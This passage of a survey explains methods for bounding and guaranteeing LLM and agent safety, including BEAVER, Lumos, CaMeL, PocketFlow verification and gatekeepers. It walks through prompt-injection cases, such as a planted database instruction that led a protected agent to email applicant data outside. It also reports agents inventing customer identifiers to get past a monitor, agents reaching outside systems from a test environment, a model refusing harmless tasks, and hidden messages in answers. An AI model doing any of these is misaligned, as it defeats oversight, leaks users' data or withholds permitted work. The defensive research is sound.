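The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the letters carries no information, so the new one is as typical as any other. This fails if a new consultant writes in a different style or someone forges a letter to fool the filter. The 95 per cent is also an average, so if one department supplies 5 per cent of the letters, every summary of its letters could contain a false claim without breaking the guarantee. As with the drug-dose problem, the remedy is a separate set of marked letters for each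 department.

A drawback of the filter is that it will remove most of the claims made by a poor model with badly chosen confidence scores, and one of them may be the allergy warning. The guarantee covers only false statements, so an empty summary satisfies it.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies conformal methods to guardrails for language models. For a given guardrail configuration, it calculates an upper limit on the risk of unsafe output that holds with a chosen probability, 1 − δ. It can also test many configurations and certify those whose risk stays below a target. To do this, it divides δ, the allowed chance of error, among the configurations it tests, much as testers divide a 5 per cent chance of error among 1,000 tasks.

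### BEAVER: bounding every response to one prompt

When a model's output is random, a response that appears once in 100,000 runs will probably not appear in a sample of 1,000. But a language model computes the probability of every possible next token before choosing one, so anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely a response is without sampling it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses them to calculate upper and lower limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt is acceptable.

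The user supplies a prompt and a checker, which is any program that reads a complete response and always gives the same verdict on it. BEAVER then builds a tree of possible responses. At each step it picks the unresolved branch with the highest probability. If the branch is an unfinished response, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of each continuation. If the response is finished, BEAVER applies the checker. The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it:

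- The lower limit is the total probability of the responses that have passed the checker.
- The upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.
- The gap between the limits is the probability of everything still unresolved.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files by writing a command. The checker forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or read the password file. After one run of the model, the possible first words are "ls" (0.60), "echo" (0.15), "rm" (0.12), "chmod" (0.05) and "cat" (0.05), plus an empty response (0.03). BEAVER explores "ls" first because it is the most likely. The limits change only when it reaches a finished command:

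| Finished command | Probability | Verdict | Limits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | allowed | 0.30 to 1 |
| ls | 0.18 | allowed | 0.48 to 1 |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | allowed | 0.58 to 1 |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | forbidden | 0.58 to 0.91 |

BEAVER stops after eight runs of the model because no remaining branch has a probability above the user's chosen tolerance of 0.08. The true probability of an allowed command is between 0.58 and 0.91.

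With this checker, BEAVER can reject a whole branch as soon as "rm" or "chmod" appears, because nothing that follows can make the command acceptable. In the example, this shortcut saves three runs and lowers the upper limit to 0.83. It also works for toxic language and banned words, but not for a rule such as "every warning in the letter must appear in the summary", because a later sentence can still supply the missing warning.

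The limits hold with certainty at every step, because each possible response has either been judged already or lies under an unresolved branch. A statistical bound, by contrast, has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that any method that expands one branch per run needs at least as many runs to resolve everything above the tolerance.

They tested five open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. These models are vastly larger than the ACAS Xu networks, though each proof here covers only the responses to a single prompt. There were three tasks:

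- **Privacy:** the model must not output any of 3,294 email addresses from the published Enron emails. Responses had at most 16 tokens.
- **Secure code:** the model continues a C or C++ program, and a set of pattern-matching rules looks for known weaknesses. Responses had at most 32 tokens.
- **Toxicity:** the model continues a provocative sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the result. The limit was again 32 tokens.

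All 300 prompts in each task included instructions designed to make the model misbehave, so the figures below don't describe ordinary use. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the lower limit is at least 0.9, risky if the upper limit is below 0.9, and open otherwise.

| Model | Privacy: average limits | Toxicity: average limits | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Secure code: risky / safe / open |
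|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51–0.52 | 0.68–0.91 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.53–0.54 | 0.03–0.32 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47–0.51 | 0.00–0.39 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.47–0.49 | 0.57–0.79 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.51–0.52 | 0.02–0.24 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The privacy limits are tight because an email address is short and the model usually has only a few candidates. For toxicity, the gaps between the lower and upper limits are 0.2 to 0.4, which is still much narrower than those from a method that samples responses and adds up their probabilities. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, that method gave limits of 0.02 and 0.95 after more than three times as many runs. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity.

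These results are better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A "safe" prompt may still lead to a violation one time in ten, far more often than one in a million. To establish a rate of one in a million, BEAVER would have to leave less than a millionth of the probability unresolved. On the code and toxicity tasks, the very unlikely tokens it discards to save memory already account for about 2 per cent of the probability. Reducing the tolerance narrows the gap, but slowly. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, a hundredfold reduction narrowed it from 0.39 to 0.15 and took 28 times as many runs.

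Response length is probably the most serious obstacle for a general-purpose model. Thirty-two tokens are perhaps two dozen English words, and the number of branches grows rapidly as responses get longer. Good behaviour can also be hard to certify because there are so many ways to word it. Wadhwa and colleagues tried BEAVER on a model that reasons in writing before it answers, checking only the answers that could follow each sampled chain of reasoning. On the toxicity task, the model decided to refuse in 301 of 500 chains. BEAVER certified only one of the resulting answers as safe and nine as risky. Most of the rest remained undecided because the model could phrase its refusal in many ways, each below the tolerance.

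The limits also depend on how the operator sets the model's randomness. Wadhwa and colleagues analysed the model's unmodified probabilities. If an operator makes the model always pick the most likely token, each prompt has only one response, so there are no others to account for. This setting reduced the number of risky secure-code prompts for Qwen3-4B from 103 to 85. BEAVER can verify the setting an operator uses, but someone who downloads the model can change that setting afterwards.

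### Which prompts, and who judges?

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method similar to BEAVER that calculates only the lower of the two limits. It also searches the tree of responses to a fixed prompt, but looks for harmful branches first. It compares the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless responses, then explores the branches that look most like the harmful ones. If this comparison is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful responses, but their total probability is still a valid lower limit.

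In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B how to make an explosive. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful response, which established only that the probability of one was between zero and 5.2 per cent. With the same effort, the guided search proved that the probability was at least 0.00004 per cent. The true value could still be anywhere from 0.00004 to 5.2 per cent, a range that spans a factor of more than 100,000. The search can show that a harmful response is possible, but it can never show that a prompt is safe.

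This and two other experiments used a list of three banned terms as the judge. In one, the prompt asked for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. A response that warned the user against hacking and then listed general networking tools counted as harmful because it named a banned tool. The proof is correct about responses that contain banned terms, but it's less clear what it establishes about harmful ones.

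In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) address the other half of the problem, which is how to cover many prompts rather than just one. Lumos is a small programming language for describing a population of prompts. It draws independent prompts from the population, runs the model on each, applies a judge, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval. In the main demonstration, two models with 7 billion parameters answered a question about each simulated road scene, such as whether a right turn was possible. The judge compared each answer with the one implied by the simulator's settings. There were 200 scenes for each combination of question and weather.

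Qwen2-VL answered the right-turn question correctly in 78 to 88 per cent of scenes in good weather but only 3 to 10 per cent of scenes with heavy rain (both ranges at 95 per cent confidence). A bound measured in good weather would not have held in rain. Chaudhary and colleagues call the rain result a critical safety failure, which is debatable. The road was always clear in these scenes, so every wrong answer was a refusal to turn. In the example they print, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor, which many driving instructors would accept. Another model, Llava, made a plainly dangerous mistake when it answered that there was no need to stop despite a barrier ahead.

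Chaudhary and colleagues also combined Lumos with BEAVER. Lumos drew 50 prompts designed to extract private email addresses, and BEAVER bounded the chance that the model would reveal an address in response to each. For Qwen-3 (4B), that chance was between 24 and 48 per cent, averaged over ten versions of the test. When they instead drew one response per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 1 to 6 per cent. Both intervals can be right because they describe different ways of running the same model.

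Safety is harder to guarantee for a whole conversation than for a single prompt. If each turn has at least a 99 per cent chance of being safe, whatever came before it, the simplest lower bound on the chance that all 100 turns of a conversation are safe is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to make the bound fall more slowly as turns are added by grouping similar turns and modelling how the margin of safety changes during a conversation.

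Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, avoid multiplying by treating a whole conversation as one trial. They start with harmful requests about weapons, cybercrime and other illegal acts from HarmBench, a public test set, and build a network that links questions with similar meanings. Each trial is a walk through this network. In the most elaborate version, the next question is likely to be closer to the harmful goal if the model answers and milder if it refuses. Another language model judges whether any reply gives away the dangerous information.

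Wang and colleagues note that a large enough search can find a catastrophic conversation with any language model, so they measure how common such conversations are. In one population, generated by random walks through a network of harmful questions, at least 70 per cent of the worst model's conversations were catastrophic. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier did best, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 did worst. The 70 per cent figure does not predict how often ordinary users would have such conversations, and a skilled attacker could produce them more often than a random walk does.

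| Method | Prompts covered | Who judges harm | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues) | One prompt, or a random sample of prompts | List of addresses, code-pattern rules or a toxicity classifier | Proven limits for each prompt, on both sides |
| Guided search (Nazeri and colleagues) | One fixed prompt | Banned-word lists in three experiments | Proven lower limit on harm |
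| Lumos (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Any population a user can program | For driving, a match with the known answer | 95% confidence interval |
| Conversation sampling (Wang and colleagues) | Walks through a network of harmful questions | A language model | 95% confidence interval |

Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign led three of these four projects and ran the only direct comparisons between BEAVER and the guided search. With the same budget per prompt, BEAVER certified more prompts as risky in all four comparisons. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, for example, it certified 47 of 50 prompts as risky, while the guided search certified 20. The Illinois team wrote its own version of the guided search, so an independent test would be useful.

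Every row of the table depends on a population of prompts that someone chose. A customer who wants to know how often the model fails in her own use would have to describe that use well enough to sample from it. This is feasible for an assistant that pays invoices, but much less so for a model she also uses for whatever comes up that week.

### Guarantees from a model's internal workings

None of these methods proves anything about untested prompts. To do that, researchers would have to reason from the network's weights, as they did for ACAS Xu. Chaudhary and colleagues consider that kind of verification fundamentally incompatible with modern language models, because it doesn't scale and the bounds it gives become too loose to be useful.

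One attempt to make proof practical starts by working out how the network operates. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, the crudest proof runs the network on all of the roughly 17 million combinations and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number makes the proof 64 times longer. If researchers have worked out that the network picks the largest number by giving it the most attention weight and copying it, they can check those two mechanisms and assume the worst about everything else. The resulting proof is much shorter but guarantees a lower accuracy.

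Gross and colleagues tried 102 such proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was network behaviour that nobody could explain. Each unexplained part may be small, but a proof has to cover the case where all of them add to the error at once, so the worst case grows quickly. These transformers had a single layer, whereas large language models have dozens and do many things that nobody has explained.

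Heuristic arguments relax this worst-case assumption. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, proposed treating the unexplained parts of a calculation as independent unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise. For example, if a model gives dangerous advice only when two internal checks fail together, and each fails once in 100,000 requests, the estimated rate of dangerous advice is one in 10 billion. No tester could have measured a rate that low. But if the same odd wording defeats both checks, the true rate could be one in 100,000.

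Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested related ideas on small transformers with up to four layers, estimating the probability of outputs too rare to appear in random samples. Methods that extrapolated from the network's internal values beat ordinary sampling, but methods that searched for inputs leading to the rare output did even better. Nazeri and colleagues point out that such estimates are not guaranteed to be correct.

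Aircraft engineers had earlier hoped to reach extreme reliability by having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining the outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, their small failure rates would multiply to give a much smaller one. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments could not justify assuming independent failures at such low rates.

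## Can the software around a model enforce a property in every task?

Because nobody can yet prove that a model will almost never make a bad request, engineers can assume that it sometimes will and design the software that carries out its requests to block the bad ones. Moon and Varshney want AI agents to have a fail-safe like a nuclear reactor's control rods, which are designed to fall under gravity if operators lose active control, whatever the cause.

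Such a proof does not refer to the task, so it would hold even when the office assistant does a job nobody has thought of yet.

### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow is a very small agent framework. A developer describes a job as a graph of nodes joined by labelled arrows, and the framework follows the arrow whose label matches the action the current node emits. Moon and Varshney chose it because larger frameworks, such as LangChain, run a similar loop.

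They start with a typed list of actions, which means that every action has a fixed form. Their version has four types. A model can ask for whatever it likes, but only a request that fits one of the four types reaches the framework as an action. They then add a policy with three rules:

- The agent reads files only inside a chosen workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It stops after a set number of steps.

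Next, they describe the model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They declare it as a procedure with no body, so a proof can assume only that it returns an action of the right type, and must hold for every such action. This assumption, which programmers call "havoc", covers careful, confused and attacker-controlled models, as well as any future model that uses the same four types.

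Two state machines model the framework. The abstract machine describes which outside events should be possible, and the concrete machine describes how PocketFlow's loop operates. In both, a step s → s′ means that request a in state s produces event e and leads to state s′. A refused request produces an event with no outside effect. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is a condition on the whole step.

A daily cap of £2,000 on the assistant's payments shows how a proof about such a machine works (the example is not from the paper). The state is the total paid so far today, and each request is to pay some positive amount x. If the total plus x is at most £2,000, the machine pays and updates the total. Otherwise it does nothing. The total starts at zero, which is within the cap, and no step can take it above the cap. The cap therefore holds after any number of requests in any order.

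To carry a result like this from the abstract machine M to the concrete machine I, Moon and Varshney prove three things about how the two match:

1. The machines start in matching states.
2. If they are in matching states and I takes a step, M can take a step with the same request that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state.
3. If M's step obeys M's policy, the matching step of I obeys I's policy.

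Their theorem is that if M obeys its policy for every sequence of requests, and the three conditions hold, then for every sequence of requests a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every step i,

Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is true.

In other words, no series of requests can make the framework emit an event that breaks the policy. The proof compares any run of I with a run of M on the same requests. The first two conditions ensure that the two machines correspond at every step. M's run is safe by assumption, so the third condition implies that I's run is safe too.

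In Dafny, the lemma RefinementInit establishes that the starting states match, and RefinementNext establishes that each step matches. Three more lemmas turn a concrete run into an abstract one, show that the abstract run is safe, and apply that result to the concrete run. Dafny took only 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph, because the proof does not depend on a neural network's weights. It then translated the verified code into executable Python. Like the seL4 proof, this proof is about ordinary software, and Moon and Varshney believe it is the first of its kind for an agent framework.

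### What the proof takes for granted

The central assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface and that the two machines represent it as an event. If the agent can reach the network by some other route, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover what the agent does there. A bug in Python, the operating system or the hardware could open such a route. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux kernel flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that had existed for nearly ten years and let a program gain privileges it should not have had. They therefore recommend also running a verified framework inside a sandbox. The assumption calls for caution because, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached outside systems from a test environment.

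The policy may also forbid less than its readers expect. In Moon and Varshney's printed lemma, a tool call is acceptable if the tool is on the approved list, whatever the call contains. If "send payment" were on the list, a payment of £50,000 would pass. Their method could express a limit on the amount, but someone would have to add it. Similarly, the rule about files requires each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If that is a plain comparison of text, the path "/work/../payroll" passes for a workspace called "/work", even though the two dots lead out of the folder. Other code may well tidy up such paths first, but the printed lemma doesn't require it, and Moon and Varshney do not discuss this case.

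Moon and Varshney found one such gap themselves. They used language models to write the formal descriptions from a template with fields for the files an agent reads and the tools it calls. One of their two test agents looked up documents, which had no field in the template. When the model writing the description could see the agent's code, it identified the mismatch and left the tool-call field empty. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true only because no tool calls were recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, and it passed all three of their quality checks, even though it did not restrict which documents the agent read. When the model could not see the code, it recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule applied to the documents. They propose a further check for rules that are true only because they have nothing to apply to.

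The method deliberately excludes truthfulness and non-deception, which can weaken the rules it does enforce. For example, if a policy requires the owner's approval for large payments, a misleading message could persuade her to approve one without any step violating the policy.

### CaMeL: a separate plan for each request

If an assistant's list of tools is fixed, email and payments stay available even while it summarises a hospital letter. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) narrows the permissions for each request. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which uses two language models, an idea from the programmer Simon Willison. The privileged model receives no outside data, only the user's request, and writes a short program to carry out that request. The quarantined model reads emails and documents but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter,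 runs the program.

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay the invoice that arrived this morning. The program might find the email, have the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. If the invoice contains hidden instructions to forward the hospital letter, the letter isn't forwarded, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice. The hidden text could still change the extracted account number, so the interpreter also labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

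A policy requiring account numbers to come from a trusted source would stop the fraud, but it would also stop a legitimate payment to a new supplier whose account number appears only on the invoice.

CaMeL relies on a stronger assumption about the model than the PocketFlow proof does. It protects the program from outside text, but it depends on the privileged model to write a sensible program. If that model added a payment to a stranger on its own, only the policies could stop it.

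### How many tasks CaMeL completes

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark that has 97 harmless tasks, such as booking travel and paying bills, and a separate set of attacks hidden in the data. They divided each task among several agents and gave each agent its own CaMeL protection, without any policies on data. For each model and setting, they also ran 949 tasks that contained an attack.

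| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL (of 97) | Tasks completed with CaMeL (of 97) | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 71 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67 | 52 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 | 37 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 41 | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27 | 13 | 2.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 completed fewer than half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, while GPT-5.5 completed about a sixth fewer. Most of the failures occur because the privileged model has to write the whole program before anyone has seen the data, and the need for another step sometimes becomes clear only afterwards. An ordinary agent would add the step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. Better models seem to anticipate more of these cases. Claude Fable 5 scored low partly because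 it refused many of the harmless tasks, perhaps associating the benchmark with attacks.

On this benchmark, GPT-5.5 completed thirteen fewer tasks with CaMeL, which prevented no attacks because none had succeeded without it. The protection could still be useful against other attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods beat every leading model tested. Even with no successes in 949 attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4 per cent, and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the benchmark.

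Turning on policies on data makes more tasks fail. Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL, with these policies on, completed 49 of the 97 original AgentDojo tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They did not run that model unprotected, so it is unclear how many of the failures were due to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and that none of 629 attacks on it succeeded. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, which now looks too generous except perhaps for the strongest models.

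Running CaMeL without policies is also risky. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked an agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a loop that could turn each instruction in the file into the corresponding tool call, so the attacker who had written the file could choose the agent's actions without changing the program. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in these tests but completed far fewer tasks.

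### Protected agents that are unsafe together

In many systems, one agent now hands out work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinating agent treated the planted text as data, and their programs did not change. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so it took the planted text as a trusted instruction. It messaged Julie and then emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

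Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In any system with a hierarchy of at least two agents, at least one untrusted source of data, and enough flexibility for the agents to pass results to one another, some user request will let untrusted data influence what an agent does next. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. With this remedy, no attack in the benchmark succeeded with any of the five models, but the number of harmless tasks completed fell again, from 71 to 64 for GPT-5.5 and from 37 to 24 for GPT-4.1.

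This guarantee also depends on the interpreter keeping its labels correct, which it doesn't always do. For example, a program might set "urgent" to "no" and change it to "yes" if the hospital letter mentions surgery. If the letter doesn't mention surgery, "urgent" stays at "no" and can keep its trusted label, even though its value now depends on the letter. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version inherits this flaw. They argue on paper that the design is safe, whereas Dafny checked the PocketFlow proof.

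### Rules for particular tasks

Other systems enforce rules specific to one kind of work. AgentSpec is a small language for writing these rules. When an agent is about to take an action that a rule covers, the software can block, log or redirect the action. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and every hazardous action by simulated robots, with a delay of milliseconds per rule. VeriGuard, from Google, writes a policy as a program, proves before deployment that the program meets its specification, and then uses it to check the agent's actions. This takes more work but gives a stronger guarantee. Both systems need someone who knows the job well enough to write the rules, and VeriGuard's policy must be finite and fixed in advance.

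Some rules apply to a whole task, so checking each call separately can't enforce them. Nikolaou and colleagues take an example from computer security: an agent that opens an incident ticket must eventually resolve it or pass it to the response team. An agent breaks this rule by never doing either, so no single action violates it. Their system, CaMeLoT, examines the privileged model's program before it runs. It translates the program into a state machine, uses a standard tool called a model checker to search for a path that breaks the rule, and sends any such path back to the model so that it can repair the program. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe programs they wrote to test it, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result shows that the two tools enforce different kinds of rules, but not how often that difference matters. The ticket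 rule also wouldn't apply to an unrelated task, such as summarising a letter.

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task, either. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of simulated customer-service tasks in which a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the checks. The study used two fairly small open-weight models and nobody has replicated it, so the exact figures may not mean much.

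Another system, Agent-C, got better results by steering the model towards a permitted action while the model was still writing its request. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent and the share of tasks completed from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. Users may therefore have as much reason to care about how a system enforces a rule as about the rule itself.

### Translating a rule into logic

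People state most rules in plain language, which must be translated into a formal language before a proof tool can check them. Dantas and colleagues' survey reports low success rates for this translation, based on the Planetarium benchmark. On that benchmark, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid, but only about a quarter had the right meaning. Planetarium contains planning problems rather than safety rules, and current models may do considerably better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Errors in meaning are more worrying than errors in grammar because software can detect bad grammar, but a proof tool will check a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning and report no problem.

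People make such errors too, or at least write formulas that are looser than their descriptions. One of the rules in Nikolaou and colleagues' security example is "Human approval before strong action", where isolating a computer from the network counts as a strong action. The formula requires only that the agent has already called the tool that requests approval, not that anyone has given it. A request about one computer would also satisfy the formula for another. In their sample of a safe program, the agent requests approval and isolates the computer in the next line, without checking the reply. This may be fine if the tool waits until a person agrees, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it does.

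To reduce translation errors, CaMeLoT has a language model choose from ten templates, such as "B only after A", instead of writing formulas freely. Ordinary software then confirms that the named tools exist and fills in the logic. This rules out malformed formulas, but the model can still pick the wrong template or tool.

Rules that apply to every task can be checked more thoroughly than rules derived from a single request. An expert can translate a payment limit into a formula once, test it on difficult cases and ask colleagues to review it, and the owner can then rely on that formula for years. When a rule is derived from a single request, probably only another program will review it before the assistant acts on it.

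## Can a guarantee cover what the system's actions do in the world?

The PocketFlow proof covers a request only until it leaves the agent framework. When the office assistant pays a £1,800 invoice, such a proof can show that the amount was within the limit, but not that the firm will have enough money for wages on Friday. To prove anything about Friday's balance, engineers need a description of how payments, income and wages change it, and that description could be wrong.

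*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety-critical AI systems should come with guarantees about what their actions do in the world. It is a position paper that sets out a research agenda and does not report a working system.

### World model, specification and verifier

In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

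- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Under the definition, the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a limit on a probability, or something comparable. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where feasible.

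The ACAS Xu proofs had no world model, which is why they left open whether the aircraft would collide.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if someone built it successfully.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
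| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic, with learned components for some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's replies |
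| 5 | None; the property must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
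| 9 | – | – | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The top level for world models needs no description of our world, because it covers properties that hold in every possible world. The PocketFlow proof comes close to this level, because it doesn't depend on what happens to a payment after it leaves the software. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people it deals with.

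### One action passes through a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is software that stands between an AI system and the world and releases an action only if the action passes a check. Suppose an AI system runs the refrigerator in which a pharmacy keeps vaccines, and tries to save electricity when prices are high (the example is not from the paper). The specification is that the vaccines stay between 2 and 8 °C. The world model makes three claims:

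- The thermometer is accurate to within half a degree.
- With the compressor off, the temperature rises by at most 0.1 degrees a minute.
- The compressor takes up to three minutes to start cooling again.

The thermometer shows 5 °C, and the AI system proposes switching the compressor off for 40 minutes.

1. The gatekeeper takes the worst case that the model allows, which is a true temperature of 5.5 °C and 43 minutes of warming. The result is 9.8 °C, so it refuses.
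2. The AI system proposes 20 minutes instead. The worst case is now 5.5 + 2.3 = 7.8 °C, and the gatekeeper releases the action.
3. While the compressor is off, a monitor compares each reading with the range that the model allows. If a reading falls outside it, an ordinary thermostat takes over.

The model gives bounds on the temperature without predicting its exact value. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, calls this a sound overapproximation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) explains that such a model can be vague as long as everything in it is true. However, the gatekeeper may then refuse harmless actions, as forty minutes might have been.

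The monitor is there in case the model is wrong. If someone leaves the door open and the temperature climbs by 0.3 degrees a minute, the reading on an accurate thermometer leaves the permitted range after about five minutes, at 6.5 °C. The thermostat then has time to act, although it could do nothing in a power cut.

Ammann describes a similar arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one. The verifier only has to show that, over the next few steps, the advanced controller will not put the system in a state the simpler one can't recover from. The extra three minutes in the pharmacy calculation serve this purpose.

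None of these checks depends on how the AI system works, so its owner can replace it with a newer one and keep the gatekeeper. When a check takes more than simple arithmetic, the AI system can be required to supply a proof with its proposal. Finding a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one. They expect AI to do much of the work of finding proofs, perhaps with a system that learns only mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a proof checker.

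A capable system might still hide a message in its choice among several acceptable answers. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is correct and unique. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But many tasks, such as writing a letter, have no single correct answer.

### What carries over to the next task

The same routine of proposing, checking, releasing and monitoring would work for a greenhouse or a power grid, and the proof checker and the language for writing models could stay the same. But the figure of 0.1 degrees a minute applies to one refrigerator, and engineers would have to write a new model and specification for each new job.

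The amount of modelling work varies widely with the task. For an AI system that translates programs from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a world model that covers only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For one that diagnoses illness, they call for a model of the human body and the environmental factors that affect disease. Supply chains fall between the two. A team funded by ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is studying how AI could manage supplies of medicines. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

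Ammann accepts that each application may be narrow, and expects generality to come from using the same workflow to build many of them. She thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it's promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. A gatekeeper might therefore protect the office assistant's bank balance but not its summary of the hospital letter.

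Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every one of them. This could work in the pharmacy, where the model might allow for someone opening the door for a minute at any time. It works much less well for messages. A set that includes everything a reader might do after an email will include something harmful for almost any email, so the gatekeeper would have to block nearly all of them.

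They also argue that guarantees could take less work over time, because developers can check new AI systems against existing specifications. This seems right for a second AI system that runs the same refrigerator, but existing specifications help less with a different job.

### The effect of doubt about the world model

A proof about the world holds only if the world model is adequate, meaning that it allows for whatever really happens. Let b be the limit on the probability of harm that the proof establishes for an adequate model, and let d be the probability that the model is inadequate. Then

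P(harm) ≤ b + d.

If b is one in a million and d is 1 per cent, the limit is 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or about 1 per cent. A better proof that lowered b to one in a billion would hardly change the limit, but halving d would nearly halve it.

This is an upper limit, because an inadequate model won't always lead to harm. If it did so one time in ten, the risk would be about 0.1 per cent. But someone would have to justify the one-in-ten figure separately, because the proof can't establish it.

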